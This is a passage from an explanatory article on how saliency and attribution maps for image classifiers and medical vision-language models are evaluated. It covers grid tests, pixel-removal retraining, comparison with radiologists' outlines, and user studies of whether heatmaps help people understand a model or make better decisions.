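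Some disagreement between methods is harmless because gradients and contributions measure different things. A user who knows which one they need can choose a method accordingly, but that doesn't help when two methods meant to measure the same thing disagree.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different methods agree more, and lets the developer set how much. But methods can agree and still be wrong. For instance, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and the gradient multiplied by the input both leave out the black parts of a killer whale, even when the classifier relies on them. To find out which methods are right, researchers need cases where they already know part of the answer.

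### Grids with disconnected parts

One way to create cases with a known answer is to arrange photographs in a grid, as Arya and colleagues did to test B-cos networks. Only attribution on the photograph of the class being explained counts as correct, so a map that spreads its attribution evenly over four photographs scores 25%.

The simple version of the test can count a faithful map as wrong, for example when the map highlights a lake in another photograph because the lake raised the score for "duck". In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) prevented this by altering the network so that each class score depends on only one photograph in the grid. Any attribution to the other photographs is then certainly wrong.

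Integrated Gradients passes this test by construction. The gradient of the "cat" score is zero for every pixel in a disconnected photograph, at every step of the path, so those pixels get zero attribution.

Grad-CAM can highlight a photograph that can't affect the score. Suppose the input contains a cat photograph and a dog photograph, and only the cat photograph is connected to the "cat" score. A feature map that detects fur has one cell for each photograph, with a value of 4 for the cat and 3 for the dog. The gradient is 1 for the cat's cell and 0 for the dog's. Grad-CAM averages these gradients to get a weight of 0.5 and multiplies both cells by it, which gives 2 for the cat and 1.5 for the dog. About 43% of the map's total then falls on the dog photograph. LayerCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead, which gives 4 for the cat and 0 for the dog.

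This error comes from averaging gradients that differ between cells. In an unaltered ResNet-50 the gradients are the same in every cell, so a failure on the altered network doesn't show that Grad-CAM makes the same mistake on the unaltered one. The failure is more relevant to networks such as VGG-16, where the gradients differ.

Rao and colleagues also point out that most comparisons are unfair, because researchers apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer and Integrated Gradients to the pixels. When Rao's team applied the methods to the same layers, they found that part of Grad-CAM's usual advantage came from the choice of layer. Smoothing the finished Integrated Gradients maps also improved their localisation considerably.

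A map can get a perfect score on a grid without showing which part of a photograph the network used. For example, a map that colours every pixel of the cat photograph equally would get a perfect score even if the network had used only the carpet under the cat.

### Removing pixels and retraining

In a deletion test, the score may fall simply because the network has never seen images with holes in them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to solve this by retraining:

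1. Train a network and make a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels, such as 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the accuracy after removing the same number of pixels at random.

The new network was trained on images with pixels removed, so the gaps are no longer unfamiliar input. If its accuracy falls a long way, the removed pixels must have carried information that it couldn't get from the rest of the image.

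A ResNet-50 retrained on ImageNet with 90% of each image's pixels removed at random still reached about 63% accuracy, compared with about 77% for the original model. Removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient or guided backpropagation ranked highest lowered accuracy no more than removing pixels at random. Methods that average squared gradients over noisy copies of the image were much better at finding pixels whose removal lowered accuracy. Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM.

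A perfectly faithful map can fail this test, so the result is less damning for Integrated Gradients than it looks. Suppose a disease always causes a shadow in both lungs, and a network uses only the left one. A faithful map ranks the left shadow first. If researchers remove that shadow from every image and train a new network, it learns to use the right shadow and still diagnoses every patient correctly. The map would score as worthless, although it described the original network exactly. The test measures whether the removed pixels held information that the rest of the image lacked.

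The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a map covers a horse precisely, removing those pixels leaves a horse-shaped grey patch, which the retrained network can learn to recognise. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed this in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They recommend filling the removed area with values estimated from neighbouring pixels, which makes the shape harder to detect, and then testing the original network without retraining. Skipping the retraining also saves a great deal of computation, because testing one method at five removal levels, with five training runs at each, would otherwise mean training 25 networks.

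### Radiologists' outlines

Medical researchers usually compare maps with the areas an expert would mark. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022), the best-known comparison, tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, on X-rays from Stanford.

AuntMinnie's news report *Solving the 'black box'* describes the study's design. The researchers used an ensemble of 30 convolutional networks for each combination of method and architecture. The maps covered ten findings, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, and medical devices. Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience drew the reference outlines. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings separately, to measure how closely experts agree.

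All seven methods did worse than the second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but it fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small or had complex shapes, which its coarse grid would make hard to outline. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the analysis, said that the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions, according to Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time*. Some clinics were already using the maps for quality assurance.

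In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) more recently tested two networks of their own on the same benchmark. They counted a hit if the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, scored 57.5%, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, scored 38.1%. Radiologists who marked the single most representative point scored 88.8%.

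The researchers had trained both networks on X-rays from the NIH, an American research hospital. These are the hit rates for all the findings that radiologists had marked at each site:

| X-rays | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 48.7% | 18.8% |
| Stanford | 54.1% | 36.8% |
| Two hospitals in Hanoi | 32.7% | 22.4% |

Hit rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the finding. DenseNet-121's hit rate was 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the NIH, but only 5.3% for thickening of the lung lining in Hanoi. An enlarged heart is large and always in roughly the same place, so a fixed dot in the middle of the chest would probably hit it often too.

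### Agreement with an expert is not faithfulness

A radiologist's outline marks where the disease is, which may not be the part of the image the network used. If a network recognises a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it, a faithful map highlights the tube and misses the outline. The map then scores low because the network relied on the tube, and a method that highlighted the lung instead would score higher while explaining the prediction less accurately.

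In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 heatmaps from a system that rates the urgency of chest X-rays. They judged 54.3% clinically acceptable but gave 26.7% the lowest grade, mostly because the maps highlighted pacemaker leads and other devices instead of the disease. The paper counts these as failures of localisation. But patients with pacemakers have heart disease, so the system could have learned to use the leads as evidence, in which case the maps were right to highlight them. The system's ratings also agreed poorly with those of an independent radiologist, at 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Editing the leads out of the X-rays and running the system again would show whether it used them.

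Comparing maps with outlines also tests the network and the attribution method together. A poor score can mean that the network used the wrong region or that the method highlighted a region the network didn't use, and the score alone doesn't show which. This doesn't matter to a hospital that only wants a coloured patch to guide a radiologist to a lesion, because a misplaced patch is unhelpful in either case.

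### Whether a map reveals a wrong prediction

Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) caution in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* that a plausible heatmap can accompany an incorrect prediction. An odd-looking map could still be a sign of an error if the network bases its errors on the wrong parts of the image.

Chapagai and colleagues measured how often this happens. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that their networks flagged were false alarms, depending on the network and hospital, so there were plenty of errors to detect. They gave each map a number for how strongly it concentrates on the chest:

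E = (share of the attribution inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest occupies)

If the chest fills 60% of the image and receives 90% of the attribution, E is 1.5. An even spread gives 1.

DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM maps had a median E between 1.55 and 1.67 at every hospital, for correct and false flags alike. The researchers then calculated the probability that a random correct flag has a higher E than a random false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They did the same for the network's confidence, measured by how far its score is from the threshold for flagging a finding:

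| X-rays | E | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Confidence was a modest guide to which flags were false alarms at all three sites, while E was useful only in Hanoi, and less so than confidence. On the Hanoi X-rays, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's flags were false alarms. The share fell to 42.1% among the half of flags with the highest confidence and to 50.3% among the half with the highest E. At the NIH, selecting by E slightly raised the share of false alarms.

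Combining E with confidence didn't help either. Among NIH flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be errors, so a detector calibrated there rated such flags as riskier. In Hanoi they were less likely to be errors, and adding E made the detector worse. Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal reflects which findings the network flagged at each hospital, because E was almost no help in detecting errors for any single finding at either one.

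E helped to catch findings that the network had missed, but only after the researchers recalibrated the detector with labelled X-rays from the new hospital. They argue that a hospital would do better to use those labels to reset the thresholds. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs well above those without it, but with the NIH threshold it detected fewer than 1% of cases, a problem that can be found and fixed without a heatmap.

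The study also illustrates the disagreement problem. For DenseNet-121, the E values of Grad-CAM and SHAP maps had rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.79, but LIME's correlated only weakly with both. For the vision transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well, but Grad-CAM's correlations with them were 0.08 to 0.22. Trusting whichever two methods agree would therefore mean accepting Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 and rejecting it on the vision transformer.

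E is a crude measure, though, because a map that highlights the wrong lung gets as high a value as one that highlights the correct lung. A radiologist would notice the difference. The results are strong evidence against an automatic check that only tests whether the attribution is in the chest. Chapagai and colleagues did not test whether radiologists could spot errors from the maps.

### Maps from vision-language models

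Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in words. Developers often explain these answers with attention maps, which show how much weight the model gives each patch of the image as it processes the text. Attention maps are a different kind of heatmap from those produced by Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, so results for one don't apply to the others.

Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared maps from four of these models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5) with regions that radiologists had marked on chest X-rays. The medical imaging conference MICCAI accepted the study for 2026, according to The New Indian Express. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heatmaps"), reports that the study used attention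 maps, and that MAIRA-2's overlapped most with the marked regions, followed by MedGemma's.

On typical cases, however, the maps were no more accurate than templates that showed where each finding lies on average. Suppose a finding is in the lower right lung in 80 of 100 patients. A template that always marks the lower right lung is correct for those 80 without using the X-ray, so a model that is also correct for 80 may have learned only the usual position. The other 20 patients are a better test of whether the model uses the X-ray. On unusual cases like these, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma did use the image to locate findings.

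Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Diagnosis*, found a similar pattern without heatmaps. When they asked GPT-4 to locate findings, it did well on those with a fixed position and poorly on those whose position varies. Hit rates like the 96.4% for enlarged hearts therefore need to be compared with the rate from always guessing the average position before they count as evidence that a map depends on the image.

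The Hyderabad team also asked two radiologists to judge maps for 124 cases, and they rated MedGemma's maps above MAIRA-2's, the reverse of the ranking by overlap. The researchers suggest that a broader map can be more useful because a radiologist also examines the area around a lesion. Two readers are too few to settle which model's maps are better, but their preference shows that overlap doesn't measure everything radiologists want. Neither ranking measures faithfulness. Removing diagnostic information made the models' localisation worse, which Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, said may mean that they diagnose first and then place the heatmap to fit.

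Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested faithfulness more directly. They divided each X-ray into 256 patches, covered them one at a time with grey, and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer changed. They then compared these changes with several kinds of map. For three versions of MedGemma, the rank correlation with Integrated Gradients maps was between −0.21 and −0.28, so the patches these maps ranked highest tended to have slightly less effect than the others.

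Covering one patch at a time can miss evidence that appears in more than one patch. The correlation may not always be negative, either. For attention maps, it was negative on one dataset and about 0.06 on another. But a faithful map should have a clearly positive correlation in most cases, and none of the methods came close to that.

To check their method, the researchers applied Grad-CAM to ordinary X-ray classifiers. For a DenseNet, the brightest point fell inside the radiologists' outline 37.5% of the time, 12.5 percentage points above a shuffled control. They conclude that the classifiers pass where the vision-language models fail. The contrast is less clear on this measure, because one kind of map from MedGemma reached 44% to 51%. They also don't report the patch-covering comparison for the classifiers.

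A simpler test sometimes shows that the map is irrelevant. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) kept each question the same but swapped the X-ray for another patient's. A version of LLaVA-Med said "yes" to every question it answered, whatever the image. No region of the X-ray is responsible for that answer, so any heatmap that highlights one is misleading. A version of MedGemma did use the image, but not reliably. It changed 53.5% of its correct answers when the new patient had the opposite diagnosis, and about 24% when the diagnosis was the same.

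### Whether maps help people understand a network

Unlike Selvaraju and colleagues' original studies of Grad-CAM, several later ones included people who saw no maps.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 1,150 people. Participants studied a network's predictions, with or without maps, and then had to predict its output for new images. In one task, the network told huskies from wolves and relied on the background. In another, it identified leaves that most people can't tell apart. Maps helped in both tasks, but not in a third, which used ImageNet photographs that the network often misclassified.

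This may be because a map shows only a location. If the network uses the snow behind a wolf, the location is enough for a viewer to work out the rule. But if it confuses two species of fox, every map may highlight the fox's face without showing which feature of the face led to the error. The researchers also found that the usual measures of faithfulness poorly predicted how much a method helped people.

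In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on images with planted spurious features, such as a tag or a blurred background, and tested whether explanations would reveal them. The methods were ineffective when the user didn't know what to look for, especially with the blur, which has no location for a heatmap to highlight. Some maps also gave false alarms, highlighting a spurious feature when the network didn't rely on it.

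These results weaken the best argument for heatmaps, which is that they can help people notice possible faults nobody had thought of. This happened with the gender bias in the classifier of doctors and nurses and the laterality markers on the COVID-19 X-rays, but both shortcuts relied on visible features with a clear location in the image.

### Whether maps improve decisions

Deciding whether to accept a network's answer is a different task from understanding the network. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people and 11 experts to decide whether a network had labelled a photograph correctly. Attribution maps, including Grad-CAM, were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. On a harder task with dog breeds, people who saw maps and the network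 did worse together than the network did alone.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested nearly 1,000 people on Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be interpretable, including ProtoPNet. Participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. When they had to choose the correct prediction from four, using the explanation for each, they were right about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People trusted the interpretable networks' explanations of wrong answers too, which is a problem for Rudin's proposal to replace heatmaps with such networks.

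In the largest test with doctors, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested both good and bad networks. They randomly assigned 457 clinicians to see a system's predictions with or without heatmaps. The clinicians diagnosed the cause of breathing failure from patients' records and chest X-rays, and were right 73.0% of the time without the system's help.

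| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary predictions | +2.9 |
| Ordinary predictions with heatmaps | +4.4 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 |
| Biased predictions with heatmaps | −9.1 |

The biased system made systematic errors, such as diagnosing heart failure in patients with a high body mass index, and its maps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. The maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points, a difference that could be due to chance, even though heatmaps should be most useful in this situation.

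Other medical studies have been much smaller. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, three radiologists each read X-rays with the network's prediction and then again with a map added. Grad-CAM did not help them detect collapsed lungs. Of the 160 maps, 70 came from Grad-CAM, 70 came from a method for transformers, ten were drawn from the correct outlines, and ten were generated at random. The last two groups are a sensible control, because a map that helps no more than a random one isn't providing useful information. However, ten maps of each kind are too few to reveal anything but a very large difference.

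*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) shows why an average improvement can be misleading. In the experiment, 220 physicians received simulated AI advice on chest X-rays. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw the relevant area highlighted were right 92.8% of the time, against 85.3% for those who saw a comparison with earlier cases. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. Highlighting mainly made physicians more likely to accept correct advice and did not help them reject wrong advice, but it still raises average accuracy if most of the advice is correct.

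Chanda and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025). They tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists diagnosing 16 images of moles and melanomas. The dermatologists' accuracy, averaged over moles and melanomas, was 2.8 percentage points higher when the AI's prediction came with an explanation than when it came alone. But the explanations also named the features that dermatologists look for, such as an irregular pigment pattern, and marked where each one was, so they supplied the information that Rudin says heatmaps lack. No group saw the same areas highlighted without the names, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the highlighting.
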